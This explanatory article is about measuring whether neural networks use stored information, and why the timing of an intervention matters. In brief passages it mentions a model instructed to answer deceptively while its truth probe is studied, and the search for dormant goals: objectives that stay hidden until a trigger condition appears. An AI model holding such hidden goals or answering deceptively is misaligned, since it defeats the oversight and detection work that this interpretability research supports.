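# How the time horizon of an intervention decides whether stored information counts as used

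## What it takes to show that a network uses information it holds

Researchers can often read information out of a neural network's internal values while it runs, but this does not show that the network's behaviour depends on that information. To show that, a researcher has to intervene by changing the information during a run and checking whether the network's behaviour changes. The result can depend on how long the researcher keeps checking, because a network may carry information for many steps before that information affects the output.

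Suppose an agent in a small grid world sees a red key at step 3. The key drops out of view, and the agent follows a long corridor until, at step 40, it reaches a row of coloured doors, of which only the red one will open. Just after step 3, a researcher alters the network's internal values to change the stored colour to blue. At step 4 the agent still walks forward, because the corridor is the same whatever the key's colour. At step 40 it goes to the blue door and fails. An experimenter who compared only the actions at step 4 would report that the stored colour had no effect.

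*Learning When to Think* (2026) trains agents on two tasks much like this one. In one, a coloured cue appears in a corridor, and the agent must later choose the matching path at a junction where it can no longer see the cue. In the other, the agent must fetch a key and carry it to a locked door, and the two are usually not in view together. *ALER* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar task, a T-shaped maze whose cue appears only in the first observation. The paper also proves a bound on how well an agent can do with limited memory. If there are K equally likely answers and the view at the junction is unrelated to the cue, an agent whose memory can take M different values chooses correctly with probability at most M/K (or 1, if M is larger than K). An agent with no memory has M = 1, so with two branches its probability of choosing correctly is at most 1/2. Any agent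 that reliably beats chance must therefore have remembered the cue all the way down the corridor, even if none of its actions on the way depended on it.

### Where the information sits between steps

An agent runs in a loop. It receives an observation, its network computes an action, and the action changes the surroundings, which supply the next observation. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. Each new input produces new activations, while the network's weights stay fixed after training.

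A recurrent network has a hidden state, a list of numbers that it passes from one step to the next. At step t it combines the old state with the new observation, h(t) = f(h(t−1), o(t)), and computes its action from the result. In the agents of *Learning When to Think*, this state has 256 numbers and changes once per step. In the example, the state would have to retain the key's colour through 37 updates.

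Transformers, the networks behind current language models, instead keep a separate running vector, called the residual stream, for each token (a piece of text or a patch of an image). Every layer adds its output to this vector, so at any depth it equals the original input plus everything the layers have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Attention moves information between tokens. Each token's vector yields a "key" and a "value". A later token computes a "query", compares it with the earlier keys, and takes in a mixture of the values, weighted by how well the keys match. In a language model the keys and values of old tokens do not change, so the software stores them in a key–value cache instead of computing them again. A colour recorded at token 3 can therefore stay in the cache, receiving almost no attention, until the query at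 token 40 matches its key, without having to survive any updates in between.

### Probes, ablation and activation patching

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. For the key and the door, a researcher would record the hidden state at step 20 in several hundred episodes, label each record with the colour of the key, train the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. If the probe predicts the colour correctly on the test records, the colour is decodable. Shchendrigin and colleagues did much the same in corridors of 50 steps. At all five positions they tested, their probes recovered the cue with 0.94 to 0.99 accuracy from the agent's separate memory slots and 1.00 from its recurrent state. Such a result shows that a simple classifier can extract the information, but not whether the network itself ever does.

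Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting its values to zero or to their average. If the behaviour collapses, it probably depended on that component, but a network can also fail because the ablation produces activations unlike those in normal operation. Careful studies therefore also remove something random of the same size for comparison. Unchanged performance is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues warn that it does not establish that the information is unused, because the network may hold a second copy or reach the same answer by another route. However, a second copy does not always preserve performance. When Shchendrigin and colleagues cut the path from the memory slots to the agent's decision, success on their most demanding maze fell by 0.28, although a probe could still recover the initial cue from the recurrent state with an accuracy of 0.98.

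Activation patching replaces internal values in one run with values recorded in another. One would let the agent see a red key in one episode and a blue key in the next, then copy the hidden state from the blue episode into the red one. If the agent opens the blue door, the copied state carried the colour in a form that the network acts on. Patching thus tests a prediction about which way the behaviour will move, where ablation tests only whether it breaks. The usual score is

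effect = M(normal run) − M(patched run),

where M is some number computed from the output, such as the network's preference for one answer over another. The formula leaves the choice of M to the experimenter, and with it the choice of when to measure. In the example, the preference for walking forward at step 4 gives an effect of zero. The preference for the red door at step 40 gives a large one.

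### Why decodable does not mean used

A probe might succeed on information that the network ignores, for several reasons. The information may be left over from an earlier stage of the computation, it may be correlated with something the network does need, or later layers may have no weights that pick it up. Apparent anticipation of a later event may also be information that helps with the current prediction, as *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) notes. It is therefore safer to call information "used" only if altering it changes some output, within a stated number of steps and for stated inputs.

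Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this distinction into a method. They studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe to predict a grammatical property from BERT's activations, then deleted the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes until none could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they checked how well BERT still predicted words. Before any deletion, it got 94 percent right when the original word was visible in the input.

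Across the six properties, how accurately a probe could read a property had essentially no correlation with how much deleting it hurt word prediction. Probes found the beginnings and ends of phrases with 85 and 83 percent accuracy, against about 59 percent for guessing, but deleting that information improved word prediction by a fraction of a point. Probes read coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) with 92 percent accuracy, and deleting those cut word prediction accuracy to 62 percent, while deleting as many random directions left it at 90. A large drop is not always good evidence that the network uses a property. Deleting syntactic dependency labels cut accuracy to 7 percent, but the procedure had to delete 738 directions, and deleting 738 random directions cut it to 12 percent.

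Elazar and colleagues made these deletions at the last layer, and they suspected that BERT no longer used the phrase boundaries by then. When they hid the word to be predicted and deleted the same information at earlier layers, the damage was greatest in the middle of the network, at layers 5 and 7 for phrase beginnings and layer 6 for phrase ends, although it was never large for beginnings. A null result at one layer therefore did not show that deletion would have no effect at another. The deletions also did not always last. When they left the word visible and deleted part-of-speech information at any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of it. The method deletes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers could rebuild the property from what remained.

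A probe can also miss information that the network uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles on a grid, which it learned to do without error. Such a model treats each patch of the image as a token and takes its answer from one extra token, the CLS token. In the basic experiment, one image contained objects A and B, and a second contained only A. Huang and Chang copied the activations at A's position from the two-object run into the one-object run. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, even though A was in both images. The reverse copy changed it from 2 to 1.

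So the middle-layer tokens for A carried something about the total count, although probes could recover the count from them only poorly. In the final layers, probes read the count from object tokens with more than 90 percent accuracy, but copying those tokens did not change the answer. Probes could read the count from the CLS token by the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only in the last ones. Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers attention is still collecting the count from the object tokens and writing it into the CLS token, which would overwrite an early patch. They call this account preliminary, and the evidence comes from one trained model and 20 pairs of very simple images. Some of the extra pairs also show that the middle-layer signal is crude. With three objects in the source image and one in the target, copying the shared rectangle raised the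 answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied this comparison to the parts of a single probe. The probe distinguishes true from false statements in the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model that they had told to answer deceptively. They split the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few "features" from a dictionary of 16,384. They ranked the features in two ways: by how closely each lined up with the probe, and by how strongly a tiny change in it would move the model's preference between the answers "True" and "False". The top 100 features on the two lists had 12 in common. Chance would give fewer than one, but most of the features that lined up best with the probe were still not among the 100 to which the answer was most sensitive.

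Ablation confirmed the difference. Removing features on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13 percent of statements with 16 features and 27 percent with 54. Removing equally sized sets that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random sets flipped 1 percent. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading by 24 percent, compared with 5 percent for the shared features. Deleting the entire probe direction, however, flipped 18.1 percent of answers. The flip rate for shared features peaked at 31 percent with 96 features and then fell to 10 percent with all 126, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answer the other way. A weak or null result can therefore occur because an intervention's effects cancel out. The study covers one model, one layer and one task.

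Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, found a similar gap in the Pythia language models, at six sizes and eight points in training. (The "lag" in the title refers to training time, not to steps within a run.) Probes decoded the target property almost perfectly throughout, but pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no detectable effect on the answer in 43 of 48 cases. This is evidence against that single direction controlling that particular answer, but the models may still use the property in some other form.

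### Unused, or not used yet

In all of these experiments, the researchers looked at a single answer, such as a word, a count, or "True" or "False". That is enough for the counting model, which stops after it answers, so a final-layer token that does not affect the answer cannot affect anything later. An agent keeps acting, and its hidden state or cache persists, so stored information that does not affect one action may still affect a later one.

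Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, dealt with the problem by choosing when to run the test. In their task, a robot lifts a block out of one of two trays and later has to put it back where it came from, at a point when both trays look empty. They prepared pairs of histories that ended in exactly the same camera image, robot position and instruction, then gave the robot's control network the memory from each history in turn. The action changed in every pair, but the robot chose the right tray with both memories and under every random seed in only 20 of 64 pairs. Even a clear effect on behaviour therefore does not show that the network uses its memory well. In a related task, the robot swaps two blocks among three trays. There they ran the test after the robot had lifted a block and before it chose a tray, when the memory ought to matter.

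They could do that because they knew when the decision would come. Researchers often don't know this, especially when they are searching for dormant goals, which are objectives that don't affect a system's behaviour until some condition is met. If an intervention on such a system shows no effect, the information may be unused, or the network may not have used it yet.

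## Measuring an effect at each later step

A researcher who does not know when a network will use a piece of information can compare outputs at every later step instead of at one. This takes two runs that are identical up to step t. At that step the researcher alters the network's internal values in one run, then lets both continue. If y(t+k) is the output of the unaltered run k steps later, and y′(t+k) is the output of the altered run, the effect at lag k is

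e(k) = y′(t+k) − y(t+k).

Lag 0 is the output that the network computes directly from the altered values, and lag 1 is the next output. When the output is a choice, y can be the probability of one option, such as the red door. For the coloured key, e(k) is zero until lag 37, when the agent reaches the doors. If chance plays a part, the researcher has to use the same random numbers in both runs or average over many pairs of runs.

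The researcher also has to recompute everything after the change. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) does this for language models that reason in a series of hidden vectors instead of words. It replaces the vector at one step, lets the model compute all the later vectors as usual, and reads the final answer. If the later vectors kept their old values, the change could affect the answer only directly, not through the later steps.

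### One curve, several summaries

A delay line is the simplest network in which an effect arrives late. Suppose it has three units in a row. At every step each unit passes its value to the next, and the third unit's value is the output. All three hold 0, no new input arrives, and a researcher sets the first unit to 1. The 1 is in the first unit at lag 0, the second at lag 1 and the third at lag 2, and then leaves the line. The output differences are therefore 0, 0, 1, and 0 from then on.

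A next-step test, at lag 1, shows no effect. A three-step window, covering lags 0 to 2, shows an effect of 1. Averaging over twenty steps shrinks the effect to 0.05, which a researcher might dismiss as noise. The table compares the delay line with two other curves over the same twenty steps.

| Output differences over 20 steps | Next step | Sum | Largest size | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at lag 2, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
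| 1 at lag 2, −1 at lag 3, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 at every lag | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the second row, the positive and negative effects cancel in both the sum and the average. Summing absolute values prevents this but still gives the same total for the first and third rows, where one curve has a single large effect and the other has twenty small ones. The maximum separates those two but becomes less trustworthy as the window grows, because each extra lag is another chance for noise to look like an effect. With a 5 percent chance of a false alarm at each of twenty independent lags, the chance of at least one is 64 percent. It is safer to report the whole curve, with any summary beside it.

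Networks can have such delays built in. *Event-driven eligibility propagation in large sparse networks* (2025) considers a recurrent network whose signals take d steps to travel from the recurrent units to the output units, so the derivative of the output with respect to a unit's activity at step t is exactly zero before step t+d. The paper modifies its training equations to allow for the delay, because they would otherwise link each output to activity at the wrong step.

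### Lagged effects in experiments over time

Statisticians have defined similar quantities for experiments that apply a series of treatments to one subject. *Time series experiments and causal estimands* (Bojinov and Shephard, 2017) analysed a year of experiments at a hedge fund that randomly assigned trading orders to people or to computer algorithms. At each step the subject receives either the treatment or the control, and the outcome may depend on the whole sequence so far. Three steps allow 8 sequences and 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible outcomes, but the experimenter observes only one sequence.

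Their lag-p causal effect compares treatment with control p steps before the outcome. It keeps the earlier history as it actually happened and averages over the treatments that could have come afterwards. With p = 1 and equal weights, this gives

effect = ½[Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)] + ½[Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)],

where the first number in each pair is the treatment one step before the outcome and the second is the treatment at the same step as the outcome. When p = 0 there is nothing in between to average over, and the formula gives the immediate effect.

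A neural network is easier to study than a hedge fund because a researcher can restore a saved state and observe both outcomes. But averaging over what happens in between can still hide an effect. Suppose the outcome is the "exclusive or" (XOR) of the last two treatments, which is 1 if exactly one of them was 1, and 0 otherwise. The first bracket is then 1 and the second is −1, so the lag-1 effect is zero, even though changing the earlier treatment always changes the outcome. *Higher order definition of causality by optimally conditioned transfer entropy* (2024) uses the same function to show that a variable can have a direct causal effect but a total effect of zero when the other input is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The researcher can avoid this cancellation by reporting each continuation separately or averaging the absolute differences.

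*seq2cause* (2026) measures how strongly an earlier event affects a later one, excluding any effect through the events in between. It replaces the intermediate events with random ones and averages over many such replacements. This would be the wrong measure for finding delayed use in a recurrent agent, because replacing the hidden states between the key and the doors with random ones would erase the colour, and the effect at lag 37 would vanish. The effect e(k) is measured with the intermediate steps free to respond to the change, so it includes every route by which the change can reach the output.

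If a ride-hailing company tests a new pricing algorithm on only some of a city's drivers, their behaviour may affect the other drivers and spoil the comparison. The company can instead run a switchback experiment, which switches the whole city between the old and new algorithms at random. But the price in one hour may still affect outcomes in the next. This is called carryover, and it has order m if the outcome depends only on the current treatment and the m treatments before it. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) cites evidence that the effect of surge pricing usually fades after one or two hours, depending on the size of the city.

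Their paper also uses the phrase "lag-p effect", but for something else. It compares p+1 treatments in a row with p+1 controls in a row, because a company wants to know what would happen if it adopted the policy permanently. The two meanings are easy to relate when effects simply add up. In the linear model of Rambachan and Shephard (2020), in *Econometric analysis of potential outcomes time series*, the outcome is

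Y(t) = U(t) + β₀w(t) + β₁w(t−1) + β₂w(t−2) + …,

where w is the treatment and U is whatever does not depend on it. A single treatment has effect β₂ at lag 2, while three treatments in a row have effect β₀ + β₁ + β₂. Economists call the curve of responses to a single shock an impulse response function, and Rambachan and Shephard give it a causal interpretation that does not require the linear model.

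If the treatment is a value fed into the first unit of the delay line, the coefficients are 0, 0, 1 and then zeros, so the carryover has order 2. Two treatments in a row have no effect on the output at the second step, but three in a row have an effect of 1 at the third. Bojinov and colleagues find that their statistical inference remains valid when the experimenter assumes the wrong order, although the variance increases slightly, and they offer a procedure for estimating the right order. For the delay line, however, a valid estimate of the two-treatment effect is still zero.

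### Transient and lasting effects

Steele, Weinberger and colleagues (2026), in *Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects*, argue that an effect measured at one moment can mislead because the system may later return to the course it would have followed without the intervention. In one of their examples, a simulated tumour grows towards a maximum size. At time 10 an intervention cuts its volume by 60 percent, back to its volume at time 0. The tumour then follows its original growth curve, 10 units of time late. The difference between the treated and untreated tumours is large at first but shrinks towards zero as both approach the same maximum. A researcher who measured only at the end would find almost no effect, so a measurement window can miss an effect by starting too late as well as by ending too early.

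Steele and colleagues propose a new definition of "no effect" to deal with this. An intervention has no effect on the system's dynamics if the path that follows could also have occurred without it, from a different starting state or starting time. By this definition, changing the tumour's volume has no effect on the dynamics. It may temporarily change the system's path by making it reach its old resting point sooner or later, or it may cause a lasting change by moving the system to another resting point that its equations already allowed. An intervention alters the dynamics only if it changes the equations themselves, for example by reducing one cell type's maximum volume from 0.8 to 0.2.

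In a trained network, the activations correspond to the volumes and the weights to the fixed numbers in the equations. Altering a hidden state therefore never changes the dynamics in this sense, even if it sends the agent permanently to the wrong door. That makes the new definition a poor test of whether a network uses information, and Steele and colleagues did not design it as one. Their distinction between transient and lasting effects is more useful here. In the delay line, a change affects one output and then disappears, whereas in a network with two stable states, it could move the network permanently from one to the other. The network uses the altered information in both cases. Steele and colleagues work with differential equations and leave estimating such effects from data to later research.

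### How long a researcher has to watch

For one class of networks, there is an exact answer. In a linear network the state h is a list of n numbers, and

h(t+1) = A h(t) + B u(t), y(t) = C h(t).

The state matrix A updates the state, B brings in the input u, and the readout C computes the output. If a researcher adds δ to the state and gives both runs the same inputs, the input terms cancel when one run is subtracted from the other. The difference between the states is δ at first, Aδ after one step and A^k δ after k steps. The effect on the output is therefore

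e(k) = C A^k δ.

In the delay line, n = 3 and δ = (1, 0, 0). Multiplying by A moves the 1 along by one place, and C reads the third place. This gives 0, 0, 1 and then zeros, as before.

According to the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, every square matrix satisfies its own characteristic equation. For an n-by-n matrix, this means that A^n is a weighted sum of the lower powers:

A^n = c₀I + c₁A + … + c₍ₙ₋₁₎A^(n−1),

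where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by C on the left and δ on the right turns this into an equation about effects:

e(n) = c₀e(0) + c₁e(1) + … + c₍ₙ₋₁₎e(n−1).

If the first n effects, from lag 0 to lag n−1, are all zero, then e(n) must be zero too. Shifting the same equation by one step gives e(n+1) = 0, and repeating this shows that every later effect is zero. Control engineers call a change with no effect at any lag unobservable. A window shorter than n steps is not enough in general, because the delay line's only effect comes at lag n−1.

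The agents in *Learning When to Think* have a hidden state of 256 numbers. If they were linear, exact measurements of the effect on 256 successive outputs would show whether a change to that state ever affects the output. But the networks in use are not linear, and without linearity the dimension of the state sets no such limit. For example, a state could be a single number x that doubles at every step, with an output of 1 once x has reached 1 and 0 before that. Changing x from 0 to 2^−50 would first affect the output at lag 50, and a smaller change would take longer.

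A different bound holds for machines with finitely many states. Straubing and Weil (2010), in *An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic*, give the example of a coffee machine that charges 25 cents and takes coins of 5, 10 and 20 cents. It has six states, one for each possible sum received, from 0 to 25 cents. Such a machine can use only the information about past inputs that is held in its current state. An intervention moves it from one state to another, and the question is how long an input must be to tell the two states apart.

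*Minimization of Automata* (2010) describes a method due to Moore that gives the answer. For a machine that gives an output each time it reads a symbol, the method starts with all n states in one group. The first round separates any states that give different outputs for some symbol. Each later round keeps two states together only if they were together before and every symbol takes them to states that were also together. After h rounds, two states share a group exactly when every input of h symbols produces the same outputs from both.

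Once a round splits no group, no later round will either, because each applies the same rule to the same groups. Since n states can form at most n groups, at most n−1 rounds can split anything. So if two states produce different outputs on any input, they do so on some input of at most n−1 symbols. *A New Perspective on Conformance Testing* gives an example with three states, which output 01, 10 and 00 on the input aa. The first and third states give the same output for the first symbol and different outputs for the second. For machines that only accept or reject, the states start in two groups instead of one, so *On the Average Complexity of Moore's State Minimization Algorithm* (2009) gives the maximum number of rounds as n−2.

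This bounds the length of the input, but the researcher still has to find the right one. With two symbols and 21 states, there are 2^20 inputs of 20 symbols, or just over a million, and each additional state doubles the number. Straubing and Weil point out that checking every input up to the bound takes exponential time, while Moore's rounds avoid this search. Given a complete table of the machine's transitions, the algorithm in *Minimal separating sequences for all pairs of states* finds the shortest input for every pair of states in time proportional to m log n, where m is the number of transitions.

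Nobody has such a table for a large neural network. A hidden state of 256 numbers, stored in 32 bits each, can take 2^8192 values, so a bound of n−1 steps is useless in practice. Even a small machine is hard to identify from outside without knowing how many states it has. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture gives the example of someone pressing two buttons for an hour, where one always turns a light on and the other always turns it off. A machine with two states would explain everything observed, but so would a larger machine that behaves differently after some sequence the person never tried.

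The effect of a change can depend heavily on the input that follows. Another lecture in the MIT OpenCourseWare collection describes a digital combination lock that opens when the last four bits entered are 0110. It has five states, for zero to four correct bits. Suppose a researcher changes its state from "no correct bits" to "one correct bit". If the next three bits are 110, the altered lock opens and the unaltered one does not. After any other three bits, both locks are shut and in the same state, so the change can never affect whether the lock opens. With random inputs, the researcher would see an effect in only one pair of runs in eight, however long they watched.

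### When the right input never comes

In the lock, the wrong input erases the stored information. A network can also keep information indefinitely and read it only when a particular input arrives. Let the state be a single bit b that never changes by itself, and let the input r be 1 when a trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The output is

y(t) = r(t) × b.

If a researcher changes b from 0 to 1, then e(k) = r(t+k), so the effect is 1 at each step with a trigger and 0 at every other step. This machine has only two states, and one trigger symbol is enough to tell them apart. But if no trigger comes, the effect is zero at every lag, however long the horizon. This cannot happen in a linear network, because the inputs cancel out. Here the input multiplies the stored bit, so it determines whether the bit has any effect.

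A longer window helps if the trigger is merely rare. Suppose the trigger has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing at each step, independently of the other steps. A 20-step window then has a 2 percent chance of containing it, and a 1,000-step window has a 63 percent chance. Reaching 95 percent takes about 3,000 steps. If the test inputs never contain the trigger, a longer window doesn't help, and the researcher has to change the inputs.

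*Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) counts two states of a Mealy machine as distinguishable only if some input sequence available in both leads to different outputs. A Mealy machine is one whose output depends on its current state and input. In the coffee machine, one 20-cent coin is enough to distinguish "nothing paid" from "5 cents paid", because only the second state then leads to a coffee. If customers had only 5-cent coins, it would take four. If they had no coins, the two states would be indistinguishable, even though the machine would still store the difference.

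The choice of outcome also matters. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) measures how many steps a recurrent agent takes to converge on its learned behaviour. Episodes usually take about 250 steps, most of them spent exploring. When the experimenters start an agent with a hidden state from an agent that has already converged, the typical time falls to about 50 steps. It returns to about 250 if they randomise only the parts of that state that a correlation analysis ranked highest. This is good evidence that the agent uses those parts. A test that recorded only whether the agent eventually converged could easily have missed this effect.

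"Unused" is therefore short for "unused within this horizon, on these inputs and for this outcome". The bounds for linear and finite-state systems can remove the restriction to this horizon, and in a linear system the restriction to these inputs can be dropped too. For a large network that is neither linear nor small enough to search, a null result supports only the claim with all three restrictions.

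### Information in use now and information used later

Information theory makes a similar distinction between the next step and the whole future, with two measures based on mutual information. Mutual information is the average amount, in bits, by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation*, Lizier, Prokopenko and Zomaya (2008) define active information storage as the mutual information between a variable's past and its next value, and describe it as the stored information currently in use. Excess entropy is the mutual information between the past and the entire future, so it includes information used at any later point.

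Suppose we make many sequences, each by drawing three random bits and repeating them forever, for example 011011011…. If we have not seen a sequence's past, its next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the past removes that uncertainty, so the active information storage is 1 bit. The whole future depends on all three random bits and has 3 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the past removes all of this too, so the excess entropy is 3 bits. The other 2 bits are in the past as well, but they do not help to predict the next value.

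Lizier and colleagues found a similar gap in cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once according to their own values and those of their neighbours. Under rule 54, regular background patterns fill most of the row, and "blinkers" repeat in one place. Active information storage was about the same in both. Excess entropy, measured at individual cells and times, was 5.0 to 5.3 bits in the centres of the blinkers but only 1.9 to 3.2 bits in the background. A single cell can hold only 1 bit, but it can in effect store more in its neighbours and get it back later. Excess entropy covers a longer period, but computing it at a given moment requires knowing what happens arbitrarily far into the future.

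In this literature, "used" means that the past helps to predict what follows. Both measures come from observing a system without altering it, so they are not causal. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) gives one reason this matters: two variables can share information simply because both depend on a third.

Obst, Boedecker and colleagues (2013), in *On active information storage in input-driven systems*, show that active information storage can overstate or understate what a system stores. One of their two example units forwards its input and stores nothing. If each input has a 70 percent chance of repeating the one before, the unit's active information storage, estimated from one past value, is about 0.1 bits, because its outputs repeat as often as its inputs do. The other unit remembers its last output and computes the XOR of that and the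 new input. With random inputs, its active information storage is zero, even though flipping its stored bit flips the next output and every output after that. An intervention would therefore find an effect at every lag. Obst and colleagues correct the measure by taking the current input into account, which gives 0 bits for the forwarding unit and 1 bit for the XOR unit.

The same problem affects measures of how information moves between variables. Transfer entropy measures how much a source's current value helps predict a target's next value, beyond what the target's past already predicts. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (Lizier and Prokopenko, 2008) compares it, in the cellular automaton rule 54, with a measure based on imposing values on the source. For influence one cell to the right, the average transfer entropy was 0.08 bits and the causal measure was 0.52. In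 the background patterns, transfer entropy was close to zero because each cell's own past already predicted its next value, even though imposing a different value on its neighbour would have changed the cell.

Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann (2014), in *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence*, illustrate this with a cracked record that keeps repeating a passage. After a while the listener's neural activity is predictable from its own past, so the transfer entropy from the sound to that activity falls to zero, even though the needle, the loudspeaker and the ear still work as before.

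## Why training makes networks store information early

Most language models learn to predict the next token. The training loss adds up the errors on every token in a text, and the model makes its later predictions partly from values it stored at earlier tokens. Training can therefore strengthen a stored value that helps predict later tokens, even if it does nothing for the output at its own step.

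### How a later error changes an earlier computation

During training, a program computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs were. It also computes the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss.

Suppose a network reads a number x at step 1 and stores h = w·x, but its output at step 1 does not depend on h. At step 2 it outputs v·h, and the correct answer is y. The loss at step 2 and its gradient with respect to w are

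loss = ½(vwx − y)², gradient = (vwx − y)·v·x.

The weight w acts only at step 1, and the loss at step 1 does not depend on it. But if x, y and v are all 1 and w is 0, the gradient with respect to w is −1, so training raises w and the network starts to store x. If v were 0, the gradient would be 0. A later error can lead to storage only if a later computation already reads the stored value, at least weakly.

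In a recurrent network, the gradient travels back through the hidden state one update at a time:

∂ℓ(j)/∂h(i) = ∂ℓ(j)/∂h(j) × ∂h(j)/∂h(j−1) × … × ∂h(i+1)/∂h(i),

where ℓ(j) is the loss at step j. In the example of the coloured key, if each of the 37 updates shrank the gradient by 10 percent, about 2 percent of it would get back from the doors to step 3. Attention offers a shorter route. The prediction at token 40 can read the key and value of token 3 directly, so the gradient can return to token 3 in one jump, as well as by longer routes through the tokens in between.

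A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so its gradient mixes the effect of those weights on the current output with their effect on later outputs. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) separates the two by treating each position i as if it had its own copy of the weights, θ(i). The total gradient is then the sum of ∂ℓ(j)/∂θ(i) over all positions i and all j ≥ i, where ℓ(j) is the loss at position j. The terms with j = i improve the output at position i, and those with j > i make position i more useful to later outputs. In a model with 410 million parameters, the part for the current output was larger throughout training.

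### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Probes can often predict later tokens from a language model's current activations. Wu and colleagues propose two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes information that is irrelevant to the current output but will help with a later one. In the breadcrumbs account, the features that best serve the current output also happen to serve later ones, without any training pressure to prepare for them.

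To tell these apart, they use myopic training. Information flows forward as usual, but the gradient of each position's loss doesn't flow back into the hidden states of earlier positions. In the two-step example, w would never change. A myopic model can still learn to read whatever earlier positions happen to contain, but training doesn't reward those positions for preparing it. The difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one, called the myopia gap, therefore measures how much pre-caching helps.

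Wu and colleagues first built a task that benefits from pre-caching. At each position, the model receives a random number x and a switch that is on with probability p. If the switch is off, the model must output x. If it is on, the model must output the sum of sin(10x) over the ten preceding positions. The efficient method is to compute sin(10x) as each x arrives, although the current output never depends on it, and to add the stored values later.

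Two-layer transformers with ordinary training did this. After the first layer, a linear probe could read sin(10x) for the current position, and after the second it could also read the sines of the ten preceding positions. The probe could not have computed the sine itself, because x and sin(10x) have almost no linear correlation. With p = 0.3, the scaled loss was 0.003 for the ordinary model and 1.03 for the myopic model, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. With p = 0.01, the losses were 0.096 and 1.10, even though a stored sine then has a 90 percent chance of never being needed.

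The gap was much smaller for ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, which corresponds to typical probabilities of 3.8 and 3.3 percent for the correct token. A version that could not see earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model got 94 percent of the benefit of context from breadcrumbs alone.

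They also tested whether the ordinary GPT-2 sacrificed current accuracy to prepare for later tokens. They trained a second model to read the ordinary model's stored states while optimising only its own next-token predictions. Its loss was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so the ordinary model sacrificed little accuracy.

Pre-caching mattered more in arithmetic. Wu and colleagues trained models to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros. Predicting a padding zero requires no arithmetic, so a model can use those steps to work on the product. On pairs of five-digit numbers padded to ten digits, the ordinary model got 99 percent right and the myopic model got 5 percent. Without the extra zeros, the myopic model got 39 percent right.

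### Does pre-caching grow with scale?

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the myopia gap grew with size. This result is harder to interpret than the GPT-2 one because they started from models that had already had ordinary training, so some of the gap may reflect how hard it is to undo what a large model has already learned. The sequences were also only 64 tokens long, so the experiment could not capture preparation for anything further ahead.

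In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) tested whether storing information competes with predicting the next token. After each input token, they inserted an extra token to make the prediction. The input token's keys and values stay in the cache for all later tokens, while those of the extra token drop out after 64 steps. This lowered the loss at all five model sizes they tried, by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and 0.068 at 1.7 billion.

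The two jobs seem to compete, but the competition did not clearly get worse with scale. The separated model's advantage over the standard model grew with size, but so did the advantage of a control that had the same extra computation and used the extra token for both jobs. The separated model beat this control by 0.019 to 0.021 at every size.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, report that a narrower ability, in which a planned word also shapes the words that lead up to it, grows with model size in the Qwen-3 models. The task also matters. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures how much information a model's processing of a prompt shares with its hidden states at the tokens it then generates. The shared information falls quickly with distance in a grammar task but persists in a path-finding task.

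### Where a feature that does not help yet comes from

A feature with no current use need not be there because of any later use of it. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, divide the gradient behind a feature at a given position and layer into three parts:

- The direct part comes from the next-token loss and passes through the feature's position.
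- The pre-cached part comes from later losses and also passes through that position.
- The shared part comes by routes that avoid that position and layer altogether.

The shared part exists because all positions use the same weights. If a feature helps at token 50, training adjusts the weights to compute it there, and the same weights may then compute it at token 10, where it serves no purpose.

To measure the three parts, Rofin and colleagues train a model and find a feature's direction with a probe. They retrain from the same starting weights with the same data in the same order. At each step, they calculate how far each part of the update moves the feature towards its value in the finished model, and add up these contributions over training.

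In one toy task, the model sees ten random tokens and must then output the token that most often followed "A". To do this, it has to record at each position whether the previous token was "A", which does not help it predict the next random token. Ordinary models gave the right first answer 99 percent of the time, and myopic ones 76 percent.

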